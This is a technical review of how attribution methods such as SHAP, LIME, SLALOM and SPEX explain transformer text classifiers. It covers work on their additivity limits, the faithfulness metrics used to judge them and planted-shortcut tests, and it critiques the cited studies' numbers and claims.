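Trained networks do use the marker. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to report how often each token occurred in a ten-token sequence drawn from an alphabet of 32. With a start marker, a model with only two neurons in the layer after attention reached 99.9% accuracy. Without the marker, models with softmax attention came close to 100% only when that layer and the token representations were both larger than the alphabet.

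Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that positions could in theory let a model tell lengths apart. But they argue that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length and far exceeds the number of input–output pairs that the layers of a model like BERT can represent. This doesn't settle the matter, because their limit applies to arbitrary pairs that a network would have to memorise, and a linear rule isn't arbitrary. A logistic regression gives the right sum for all those sequences without storing any.

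Even with a start marker, a transformer can fail to match an additive model on very long texts. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) consider a fixed opening followed by $n$ copies of one token. They prove that as $n$ grows, the last token's representation converges to the one it would have if the token stood alone. Their result covers rotary encoding, and in Llama 2 the convergence was already visible in the first attention layer within 500 repetitions. An additive model's output would keep growing with each copy, so these transformers can't match it at every length. The theorem doesn't rule out a close match at the lengths of film reviews.

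### Transformers trained on a linear rule

To test whether real transformers learn additive rules, Leemann and colleagues built a dataset in which the log-odds of a positive label are the sum of the words' weights. The vocabulary has ten words. "Perfect" has a weight of 1.5, "best" 1.0 and "good" 0.6, while "worst", "bad" and "ok" have the corresponding negative weights. The other four ("the", "we", "movie" and "watch") have a weight of zero. For each text, a program draws a random length averaging 15 words, picks the words at random, and draws a positive or negative label with the probability given by the sum.

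They trained several models on these sequences and then tested them on "perfect" repeated more and more times. Small fully connected networks, which have no attention, reproduced the rising line well. BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 gave almost constant outputs, and adding layers didn't change this. These were unmodified models with positional embeddings, and the BERT models had their start marker. These features could have let the models avoid the limit in the proof, but the models didn't learn to use them that way.

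For the fully connected network, SHAP gave each "perfect" a score of about 1.5 at every length, which is the weight in the rule. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short sequences and too low in long ones. SHAP scores have to add up to the output minus a baseline, so if that difference is 6 at every length, two copies get 3 each and twelve copies get 0.5 each. The scores correctly divide up the model's output, but someone using them to learn about the data would wrongly conclude that each "perfect" contributes less in a long text.

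The repeated-word test is extreme, because "perfect" makes up only a twentieth of the words in the training data and a model would practically never have seen ten in a row. On ordinary sequences from the same dataset, the transformers came closer to additivity. Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model to the outputs of each trained transformer on 10,000 new sequences. The mean squared error, in log-odds, was 0.26 for a one-layer BERT and 0.25 for a two-layer GPT-2, so the linear model was typically off by about 0.5. The true log-odds in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 2.4. The linear model probably fit this well because most of the sequences have between 10 and 20 words, so multiplying an average by 15 approximates a sum fairly well.

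One test shows, without any assumption about positions or markers, that a real BERT isn't additive. A four-layer BERT gave both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" log-odds of 2.5. In an additive model, even one with a different weight for each position, the second "perfect" must therefore have a weight of 0. The same BERT gave "worst" −2.6, so an additive model would have to give "worst perfect" −2.6 too, but BERT gave it 0.0.

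### SLALOM: two scores per word

An output of 0.0 is close to the average of 2.5 and −2.6. Leemann and colleagues therefore propose a surrogate that averages instead of adding. They call it SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), and it gives each word $t$ a value $v(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

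A word's value is the log-odds it would produce on its own. Its importance determines its weight in the average when other words are present. Adding the same number to every importance changes nothing, so the method fixes their sum.

Suppose "great" has value 2 and importance 1, and "the" has value 0.5 and importance −2. Then "great" scores 2 and "great great" also scores 2, because the average of two equal numbers is that number. For "great the", the weights are in the ratio $e^{1}$ to $e^{-2}$, or about 0.953 to 0.047, and the output is

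$$0.953 \times 2 + 0.047 \times 0.5 \approx 1.93$$

One "the" hardly changes the output, but twenty copies next to a single "great" reduce the weight of "great" to about 0.50 and the output to 1.25. Although "the" has a positive value in this example, each one added to "great" lowers the output. No single score for "the" could express this, because adding the word raises an output below 0.5 and lowers one above 0.5.

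In principle, a researcher can get both scores by running the model on very short texts. The output for a single word is its value, and the output for a pair shows how the two words share the weight. For "great the", the output of 1.93 means that "great" takes about 95% of the weight, so its importance is 3 higher than that of "the". Leemann and colleagues found this procedure numerically unstable, so in practice they fit the scores to thousands of samples. The faster version of SLALOM uses random two-word sequences drawn from the text, and the more accurate version uses copies of the text with up to five words deleted.

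Based on BERT's answers to the single words, SLALOM gives "perfect" a value of 2.5 and "worst" a value of −2.6. With equal importances, it predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", and BERT's true output is 0.0. SLALOM also described the transformers trained on the linear dataset better than a linear model did. Its mean squared error was 0.07 for the one-layer BERT, compared with 0.26 for the linear model, but the difference was only 0.22 to 0.25 for the two-layer GPT-2. Transformers can represent SLALOM exactly, and when Leemann and colleagues trained transformers on data that followed a SLALOM rule, they could closely recover the original scores.

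The two scores appear to capture different things in real reviews. Leemann and colleagues compared them with the word weights of a naive Bayes classifier on IMDb film reviews. The rank correlation averaged 0.64 for the values and 0.34 for the importances. On Yelp restaurant reviews, they tested plausibility by measuring how well each score separated words that people had marked as relevant from the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, importances scored 0.724 and values 0.716, a difference too small to support a strong conclusion.

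In a case study, Leemann and colleagues scored the roughly 1,200 tokens in 15 IMDb reviews for a BERT classifier and kept those with an importance above 2. Several of the words with strongly negative scores weren't obviously negative, including "anyway", "somehow", "maybe" and "surprised". The researchers flipped the label of a positive review by adding some of these words in four small edits that barely changed its meaning. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something real about the model, but it's a single hand-made example, and LIME or SHAP may well have found the same words.

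### Predicting outputs and ranking words

A local explanation only has to be accurate near one input, and how accurate depends on what the reader wants to do with it.

Given a text of three equally important words with values 3, 2 and 1, a SLALOM model outputs their average, 2. Leave-one-out gives the words scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which rank them correctly by their effect on the output. But adding the first two scores predicts that removing both words would lower the output by 0.5, to 1.5. The output actually falls to 1, the value of the remaining word, so the predicted drop is only half the real one.

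Leemann and colleagues tested both abilities on real reviews. To test prediction, they removed up to ten random tokens and compared the change in the model's output with the change that each explanation predicted. The more accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less mean squared error than the closest competitor, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the output among the tokens. LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation had similar errors, and Leemann and colleagues suggest that this may be the limit for methods that give each word one score.

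SLALOM's advantage may come partly from having two numbers to fit per word instead of one, and partly from the data it is fitted to. The accurate version is fitted to copies of the text with a few random deletions, which closely resemble the test inputs, while LIME's copies are often missing far more words. Fitting an additive model to the same lightly edited copies would be a fairer comparison and would probably narrow the gap.

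SLALOM loses its advantage when the scores are used to rank words. The insertion test starts from an empty text and adds the highest-scoring words first. The faster the prediction approaches its final level, the lower (and better) the result. On IMDb, averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, SLALOM and SHAP tied at 0.032. In the deletion test, which measures comprehensiveness (higher is better), SHAP got 0.868 and SLALOM 0.866. On Yelp reviews, SHAP scored 0.854 in the deletion test, clearly ahead of the fast version of SLALOM at 0.801 and the version built for accurate prediction at 0.687.

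These tests use only the order of the scores, so doubling every score wouldn't change the result. This is why SHAP can tie with a surrogate that predicts outputs much better. For the same reason, a good result doesn't show that removing a word with a score of 0.4 would lower the output by 0.4.

SLALOM's rankings may also suffer from the way Leemann and colleagues reduce its two scores to one. They rank words by $v(t_i)\exp(s(t_i))$, which they present as proportional to the rate at which the output changes as word $i$ becomes more present. Their own derivation gives that rate as

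$$\alpha_i\,\bigl(v(t_i) - F\bigr)$$

and the term with $F$, the output for the whole text, disappears in the last step. For "great the", their formula gives "the" a small positive score of 0.07, although "the" pulls the output down from 2 to 1.93. The two rankings are only guaranteed to agree when $F$ is zero. In a strongly positive review, their formula gives positive scores to all mildly positive words, including those that lower the output.

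### Interactions between particular words

SLALOM handles one cause of non-additivity, which is that each word's share of the average depends on the other words. It assumes that a word's value and importance are the same in every context, so it misses the effects of specific combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives an example in which a language model classifies "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Masking "never" turns the prediction negative. Methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which hides that the effect depends on the pair.

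SLALOM couldn't represent this pair either. Its output is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest value in the text. If "never" and "fails" are each negative alone, then SLALOM's output for "never fails" has to be negative too.

Kang and colleagues fit a surrogate that includes terms for groups of words. If $S$ is the set of words left visible, the surrogate is

$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

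where each $T$ is a group of words, $F(T)$ is its coefficient, and the sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's words are visible. If every group has a single word, this is an additive model. The number of possible groups is enormous, but Kang and colleagues found that a small number of them, usually with fewer than five words each, account for most of a model's behaviour. Their method searches for those groups and can handle about 1,000 words, where earlier methods for interactions stopped at around 20.

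The SPEX experiments measured fidelity with $R^2$, which is 1 if the surrogate predicts the output perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. On long inputs, SPEX improved fidelity by up to 20% over methods that give one score per word. The experiments covered film reviews and two question-answering tasks, with DistilBERT and a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. Hidden words were replaced with a blank token instead of deleted, so every copy had the same length and the gap can't come from changes in text length.

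A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), reached similar fidelity with about a tenth as many model runs. The researchers noticed that when a group of three words matters, the pairs inside it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees are good at learning this kind of nested structure, so they train the trees to imitate the language model on masked copies of one text and then extract the important groups from them. They compared this method with an additive model fitted by regression to the same copies, the kind of control that the SLALOM experiments lacked. The additive model's fidelity levelled off as the number of copies grew, while that of ProxySPEX kept improving, and the gap averaged roughly 15% to 25%.

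Butler and colleagues add that SHAP did far worse than such a regression in the earlier SPEX experiments. Its $R^2$ was below zero, meaning that SHAP scores predicted the output on randomly masked text worse than guessing the average would. This is compatible with SHAP's good rankings. Kernel SHAP forces its surrogate to be exact for the full text and the empty one, whereas these tests hide a random half or so of the words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that locality is a modelling assumption about which perturbations should stand in for nearby counterfactuals.

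Interactions also affect which words an explanation should pick out. Butler and colleagues used each method to find the set of words whose removal would change the output most, and the sets from ProxySPEX changed it over 20% more than those from the additive model. The two words with the highest individual scores aren't always the best pair to remove, for instance when a third word repeats the meaning of one of them. So the tie between SLALOM and SHAP doesn't show that additive scores are as good as possible at finding influential words.

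The drawback is a longer explanation. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to keep the fidelity of the full set of trees, and many of those terms are combinations of words. A list of 200 overlapping groups would be even harder to read than the long lists of single words that LIME is designed to avoid.

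## Testing faithfulness by removing words, within one model and across models

The deletion and insertion tests that compared SLALOM with SHAP belong to a larger family of tests, in which a researcher removes or keeps the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks the effect on the output. These tests can show that one explanation method works better than another on a given model, though the result depends on how the researcher removes the words. They are much less useful for showing that one model is easier to explain than another.

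### The formulas

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its own answer on text $x$. Write $x_{-k}$ for the text without its $k$ highest-scored words and $x_k$ for a text made of only those words. Then

$$\mathrm{Comp}_k = p(x) - p(x_{-k}), \qquad \mathrm{Suff}_k = p(x) - p(x_k)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the answer collapses without its top words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone are enough to keep the answer. Researchers usually average over several values of $k$, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. One such average is the area over the perturbation curve:

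$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[p(x)-p(x_{-k})\bigr]$$

The researcher chooses $L$ in advance and averages the result over all texts. Another option is to remove one word at a time until none of the $n$ words is left, plot the probability after each step, and take the area under that curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_{-(k-1)})+p(x_{-k})}{2}$$

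Here lower is better, because a good ranking makes the probability fall early.

The logistic regression that labelled "Great cast, boring plot" positive shows how these numbers behave. Its weights rank the words "great", "plot", "cast", "boring".

| Words removed | Log-odds | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| great | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| great, plot | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| great, plot, cast | −1.5 | 0.18 |
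| all four | 0 | 0.50 |

With $k=1$, comprehensiveness is 0.67 − 0.21, which is 0.45 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. The model assigns "great" alone a probability of 0.88, so sufficiency is −0.21. A negative value means that the model is more confident with the top word alone than with the whole review. AOPC with $L=2$ is 0.31, and the area under the deletion curve is 0.29. An explanation that wrongly ranked "plot" above "great" would have an area of 0.39.

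### Why two models can't share a scale

Comparing comprehensiveness between models can mislead even when both explanations are exact. A second classifier with every weight half as large ranks the words identically, and each word's attribution score still equals its true effect on the log-odds. But the second model is less confident, so deleting "great" lowers its probability only from 0.59 to 0.34, and comprehensiveness is 0.24 instead of 0.45.

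Counting how many words must be removed to flip the label avoids this, since halving the weights doesn't move the point where the log-odds change sign. But if the original classifier has a constant of 2 instead of 0, the review's log-odds are 2.7. They drop to 0.7 without "great" and to 0.5 without "plot" and "cast" as well, then rise to 2.0 when no words are left. The label never flips, because this classifier classifies a review as positive unless the words give enough evidence against it. The explanation would therefore get the worst possible score, even though it is still exact.

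Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found the same problem in transformers. They took eight ready-made classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa for each of four datasets. For 200 texts per classifier, they ranked the tokens with integrated gradients, then replaced them one by one with the model's unknown-word token, highest score first, until the label changed. Their score is

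$$1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{n_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of texts, $n_k$ is the number of tokens in text $k$, and $C_k$ is the number masked when the label changed. A text whose label never changes counts as fully masked and adds nothing to the score. Crothers and colleagues call this fidelity, but it has no connection with the fidelity of a surrogate, so "masking score" is a clearer name.

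| | Film-review sentences | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification score (F1), BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| Classification score (F1), RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Masking score, BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Masking score, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Label never changed, BERT | 35.0% | 9.0% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
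| Label never changed, RoBERTa | 35.5% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 14.0% |

An earlier paper found lower scores for RoBERTa and suggested that it might be less interpretable than BERT. RoBERTa also has the lower masking score in the Wikipedia column, 11.8 against BERT's 30.4, although the two models classify equally well. Here the gap looks more like a fault in BERT than a point in its favour. The task is to detect toxic comments, and about 91% of the comments are inoffensive. Removing words from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, so a good model should keep its label. RoBERTa did so on 86% of the texts, while BERT changed its label on 91% of them. If the sample has the same mix as the dataset, BERT must have switched to "toxic" on roughly four in five of all comments once enough words were missing.

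RoBERTa's score means that it needed 88.2% of tokens masked on average, but most of the comments in that average never flipped and count as 100%. The average for the 14% that did flip works out at about 16% of tokens, compared with about 67% for BERT's flipped comments. Counting only flipped comments would therefore reverse the ranking of the two models. That comparison wouldn't be fair either, because the two groups contain different comments.

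A model can also keep its label after the top-ranked words are masked, even when those words are sensible choices. For "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a positive review, integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking these three words lowered the probability of a positive label from 99% to 72%. Masking two more brought it back up to 95%, and the text contributed nothing to the score.

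Crothers and colleagues point out that masking important words until the label flips is close to an adversarial attack, a small edit meant to fool a classifier. A model that resists such edits gets a lower masking score. When they retrained the classifiers on attacked texts to make them more robust, the scores changed erratically. BERT's score on ordinary Civil Comments texts rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on which attack supplied the training examples. They conclude that masking scores are meaningful for comparing explanations of one model but inappropriate for ranking models by interpretability.

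### Texts the model has never seen

A logistic regression on word counts gives a sensible sum for any set of words, but a transformer's output on a half-empty sentence is harder to interpret. Crothers and colleagues compared the internal representations of masked and unmasked texts. In film-review sentences, which averaged 12 tokens, masking two tokens moved the representations far from those of unmasked sentences. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning that they don't resemble the training data.

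The usual objection to removing words is that nobody can tell whether the model's confidence fell because it lost information or because the text looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), don't find this convincing for a single trained model, because the researcher replaced the words and therefore knows what changed the prediction. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike anything in training, the output depends heavily on things that nobody meant to explain, such as the network's random initial weights.

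Their example is a BERT model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The score of "superb" is the model's probability for "superb" minus its probability for that token, and the model had no way to learn the second probability. Two copies of the model trained from different random starts could agree on every real word and still give "superb" different scores.

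Despite this objection, deletion tests accurately measure how a particular model responds to missing words. But it is a mistake to present the results as an account of what the model learned about film reviews.

Hase and colleagues also compared how much five ways of removing words reduce accuracy, using the same random words and ten trained copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets. Using the mask token or blocking the model's attention to the removed words reduced accuracy least. For BERT on film-review sentences, replacing a word's representation with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using the mask token. Averaging over replacement words proposed by a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unusual the altered text is to the model, though, because a proposed word can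 change the sentence's meaning and make a different answer correct.

A test can easily give good scores to bad explanations. In a further experiment, Hase and colleagues picked random sets of words, computed the sufficiency of each, and kept the best set, using about 1,000 model runs per text. This random search beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. On a dataset of sentence pairs, its sufficiency was −1.5 percentage points, against 20.0 for LIME (lower is better). When the model's behaviour on fragments is arbitrary, it's easier to find a few words that push its confidence to nearly 100%. A near-perfect sufficiency is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on those words when it reads the whole text.

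Hase and colleagues address this by training the model on partly masked texts as well as whole ones. Comprehensiveness then fell, by up to 24 points for random search. The ordinary models are easier to explain by that measure, but the researchers warn against choosing them for this reason, because part of the models' advantage comes from unplanned behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### Fluent edits in place of gaps

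Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, keep the same model and replace the highest-scored words with new ones that read naturally, instead of leaving gaps. They fine-tuned separate language models as editors that fill in the blanks in a text to match a target label. The test starts by blanking the top 10% of tokens and goes up in steps of 10% until the classifier's answer flips or half the text is blank. The fewer tokens the editor needs to replace to flip the answer, the more faithful they consider the attribution method.

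The classifier was Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, used both fine-tuned for each dataset and in a general instruction-following version. The test for strange inputs measured how improbable each text was to the model and flagged those beyond the 99th percentile of 200 original texts. For the instruction-following version, on film-review sentences with words chosen by the size of the gradient, the test flagged 97.5% of texts when the words were replaced with the unknown-word token, 94.8% when they were replaced with a mask token, and 19.9% when they were deleted. With the editors, it flagged between 1.4% and 8.3%.

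The detector flagged almost nothing for the fine-tuned version, whichever replacement Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used. Fine-tuned models may cope well with gaps. But the detector may also have stopped working, because they cite research showing that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language a model needs to notice unnatural text.

The choice of replacement also affected which attribution method ranked best. All the replacements gave similar rankings for the fine-tuned model, but only the three editors gave similar rankings for the instruction-following model.

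Few methods did well. On film-review sentences with the fine-tuned classifier and the smallest editor, gradient size needed 33.5% of the tokens on average, leave-one-out 35.5% and random choice 44.6%. Kernel SHAP needed 44.1% and integrated gradients 45.7%, about the same as random choice. The test may have been unfair to integrated gradients, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed the integral in only five steps, far fewer than usual. When the instruction-following model sorted news articles by topic, no method consistently beat random choice.

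The editing test also measures something slightly different from removal. In "The film was very good", an editor can flip the label by changing "very" to "not", although deleting "very" would hardly affect the prediction. A flip therefore shows that replacing a word can change the label, but not that the original word supported the answer.

### Keeping the same amount of text

For models that generate text, researchers have also tried a softer kind of removal. Each word's attribution score, between 0 and 1, becomes the probability of keeping it, and the test sets the representations of the other words to zero. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the model's next-word probabilities and $\Delta_0$ is the change when every word is zero, soft sufficiency is

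$$\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft comprehensiveness is the change divided by $\Delta_0$ when each word is removed with probability equal to its score. Higher values are better, unlike in the earlier definition.

Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method that gives words high scores overall keeps more of them and so preserves more of the output, whether or not it ranks the words well. On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, random scores had a better soft sufficiency (0.132) than DeepLIFT, an established gradient-based method (0.087), but they kept 80 words on average while DeepLIFT kept 20.

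Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose four words have scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the test keeps 40% of them on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, which lowers the average to 22%. Choosing the power separately for each method makes them all keep the same expected share of the text, $\pi$. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

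After the correction, every attribution method beat random scores on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, for both a Llama and a Mistral model. On comprehensiveness, several methods averaged below random for each model. Huang and Chan's own new method, Grad-ELLM, came first on comprehensiveness for both models, but on one of them it beat random scores by only 0.520 to 0.499, and they also designed the test. On film-review sentences with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

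The correction makes scores comparable between methods on one model, but not between models. On a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 1.89 on one model and 0.40 on the other. Random scores contain no information about either model, so the difference must come from how the models react to missing text.

### Random words as the yardstick

Since random explanations can do so well, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the comparison into the score. For a given text, they keep only the top 20% of tokens and measure how much of the prediction survives:

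$$\frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for its answer on the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score with only the chosen tokens and $s(\emptyset)$ the score with an empty input. In their example, the scores are 0.78, 0.72 and 0.50, so 79% survives. They repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, and 50% is chance.

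One study tested seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from each of four English datasets, scoring tokens by attention weights and by gradients. It removed the remaining tokens by deletion or by infilling, which replaces them with pieces of text from other examples, excluding words that give away the label.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, mostly for gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these anti-faithful, which is too strong for the nine between 45% and 50%, because the confidence intervals they report for individual win rates often extend about five points either way. The lowest win rate, 29.5% for GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI, is more worrying. In e-SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

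Even when researchers compare each model with its own random baseline, which model is easier to explain depends on whether they delete words or infill them. On e-SNLI with deletion, attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% for Llama 3.2 and 77.3% for Qwen 2.5. With infilling, the win rate for Llama 3.2 dropped to 42.6%, while the rate for Qwen 2.5 barely changed, at 77.5%.

Deletion doesn't always give the higher win rate. On IMDb, whose reviews are much longer, Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infilling. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and trusting a result more when the two methods agree. This is sensible, but two imperfect tests can agree and still both be wrong.

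Basu and Chakraborty also asked whether people find more faithful explanations more plausible. In e-SNLI, human annotators highlighted the words that justify each label. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between an explanation's overlap with those highlights and its win rate was between −0.02 and 0.03, over 351 to 493 examples for each combination of model and method. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are independent.

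The data don't support quite so general a claim, since they cover one dataset and three of the seven models. With a standard prompt, GPT-2 classified only 31% of the sentence pairs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three labels, and there is little reason to expect the evidence behind a guess to match a person's evidence for the right answer. The gradient explanations had average win rates of 30%, 51% and 55% for the three models, so many of them were no better than random sets of words. A stronger test would use a model that does the task well and an attribution method that clearly beats chance. The result still supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness.

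### Probability or log-odds

The scale of the output also affects these tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examines small decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. One run takes a fraction of a second, so a SHAP explanation with 512 runs takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models.

These models are often nearly certain, so their probabilities saturate. Delaunay therefore ran Kernel SHAP on the log-odds instead of the probability, reusing the same model runs, and measured comprehensiveness on both scales across four models. The log-odds version did significantly better when comprehensiveness was measured in log-odds (p = 0.004 after adjusting for the number of comparisons), but there was no detectable difference when it was measured in probability (adjusted p = 0.61).

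This is roughly what one should expect. A method that divides up the log-odds is better at finding words that change the log-odds, and a different choice of scale can hide the advantage. The gain isn't uniform either. For the smallest model, with 100 examples, ordinary Kernel SHAP still had the higher log-odds comprehensiveness in two of four comparisons:

| Task and question type | Kernel SHAP | Log-odds SHAP |
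|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, multiple choice | 4.71 | 4.93 |
| Sentence pairs, true or false | 4.99 | 4.81 |
| Medical triage, multiple choice | 2.87 | 2.81 |
| Medical triage, true or false | 2.46 | 2.68 |

How words were removed mattered more than which of these two methods was used. On the multiple-choice sentence pairs, the comprehensiveness of log-odds SHAP, measured in probability, was 0.66 when words were deleted and 0.60 when they were replaced with a mask placeholder. A random ranking scored 0.20 with deletion and 0.30 with the placeholder. The placeholder disturbed the model even when it replaced unimportant words, which reduced the lead of log-odds SHAP over the random ranking from 0.47 to 0.30.

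Of the methods Delaunay compared on sentence pairs, leave-one-out was the most plausible, in that it agreed best with the words annotators had highlighted. But it was less faithful than LIME and both versions of SHAP, as measured by comprehensiveness.

### Planting the right answer

All these tests infer what the model relied on from how it reacts to altered text. Another approach is to train the model to rely on a word chosen in advance. A researcher adds a meaningless word to the training texts of one class, so that it predicts the label perfectly, and checks that the trained model uses it. A faithful attribution method should then rank that word first. Bastings and colleagues set out a protocol of this kind for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite it for the point that how much an explanation can be trusted depends on both the task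 and the model.

A researcher can give an instruction-following language model a shortcut in the prompt instead of training it in. Delaunay wrote 86 test cases around routine medical notes that the model would normally call non-urgent. The prompt contains an extra rule telling the model to answer "immediate" if the note contains certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Depending on the case, the rule requires one particular code word, either of two, or both. Some prompts also mention a decoy that has no effect.

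The method depends on the model following the rule, and the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so in only 33.7% of cases. When the model doesn't follow the rule, it didn't rely on the code word, so an explanation that leaves the word out may be correct.

The clearest result is for notes that contained two code words, either of which was enough. Leave-one-out struggles here, as it did with "superb" and "excellent". Delaunay tested whether an analysis of pairs of words could identify this relationship. The analysis succeeded in 89.3% to 100% of cases using log-odds, and in 57.1% to 82.1% using probability. When both words had to appear, the two scales performed about equally well. Log-odds has a clear advantage on the either-word notes, whereas in the comprehensiveness test on natural text it had one only when the test was scored in log-odds.

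Delaunay also built emergency-room notes in which some sentences describe serious symptoms and others are alarming but medically irrelevant, such as a mention of a worried family. Between 48% and 56% of the top-ranked words fell in the symptom sentences, compared with about 33% for a random ranking. This test measures whether the explanation points to the medically correct evidence. The smallest model triaged only 64% of these notes correctly, and although Delaunay counted only those notes, the model may have reached some of its correct answers from other words. As with "Gatsby" in the film reviews, a word's importance as medical evidence can differ from its importance to the model, so this test doesn't directly measure faithfulness.

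Planted shortcuts are also unusually simple. One code word decides the answer, whereas a real review spreads its evidence over many words that modify one another. A method clearly fails if it misses a planted word that the model used, but finding the word shows only that the method can detect a strong, isolated signal.

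## One task given to a classical model and to a transformer

Real data rarely come with a known correct explanation, so some researchers use a second model as a reference. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) explains a language model that predicts people's income from census data, and treats the SHAP values of boosted decision trees trained for the same task as a "proxy ground truth". The idea is appealing because, if two models do a task about equally well, you might expect the same reasons from both and suspect one of the explanations when the reasons differ.

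The reasons usually do differ, for text as well as for tables. Whether this counts against an explanation is a separate question.

### Important words in reviews

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, trained several models on the same reviews, including a linear support vector machine, boosted trees, BERT and an LSTM with attention. An LSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time, and attention gives each word a weight before the network combines them. The models had to tell positive from negative restaurant reviews, do the same for single sentences from film reviews, and tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes that crowd workers had written. BERT classified the most texts correctly on every task:

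| Accuracy (%) | Restaurant reviews | Film-review sentences | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 92.3 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
| Boosted trees | 88.8 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9 | 82.6 | 88.4 |
| BERT | 95.5 | 92.2 | 90.9 |

Lai and colleagues scored the words of each text with LIME, with SHAP and with a built-in score that each model provides. For the support vector machine, the built-in score is the size of the word's coefficient. For the trees, it is the average improvement in training loss when a tree splits on the word. For the LSTM and BERT, it is the attention weight. These built-in scores measure different things, so some disagreement between them is inevitable.

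To compare two explanations, Lai and colleagues took the $k$ words with the largest scores in each, ignoring whether a score was positive or negative. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of words, their overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. For one restaurant review, the support vector machine's ten highest built-in scores included "sauce", "seating", "fresh", "quick" and "favorite". The trees' top ten shared six words with that list. Together the two lists contain 14 different words, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Lai and colleagues print the top ten words for all four models, and counting the shared ones gives:

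| Words shared out of ten | Built-in scores | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine and trees | 6 | 7 |
| Support vector machine and LSTM | 5 | 6 |
| Support vector machine and BERT | 1 | 3 |
| Trees and LSTM | 4 | 5 |
| Trees and BERT | 1 | 4 |
| LSTM and BERT | 5 | 4 |

The review has about 55 distinct words, so two random lists of ten would share 1.8 words on average. The lists based on the built-in scores of BERT and the support vector machine overlap no more than that.

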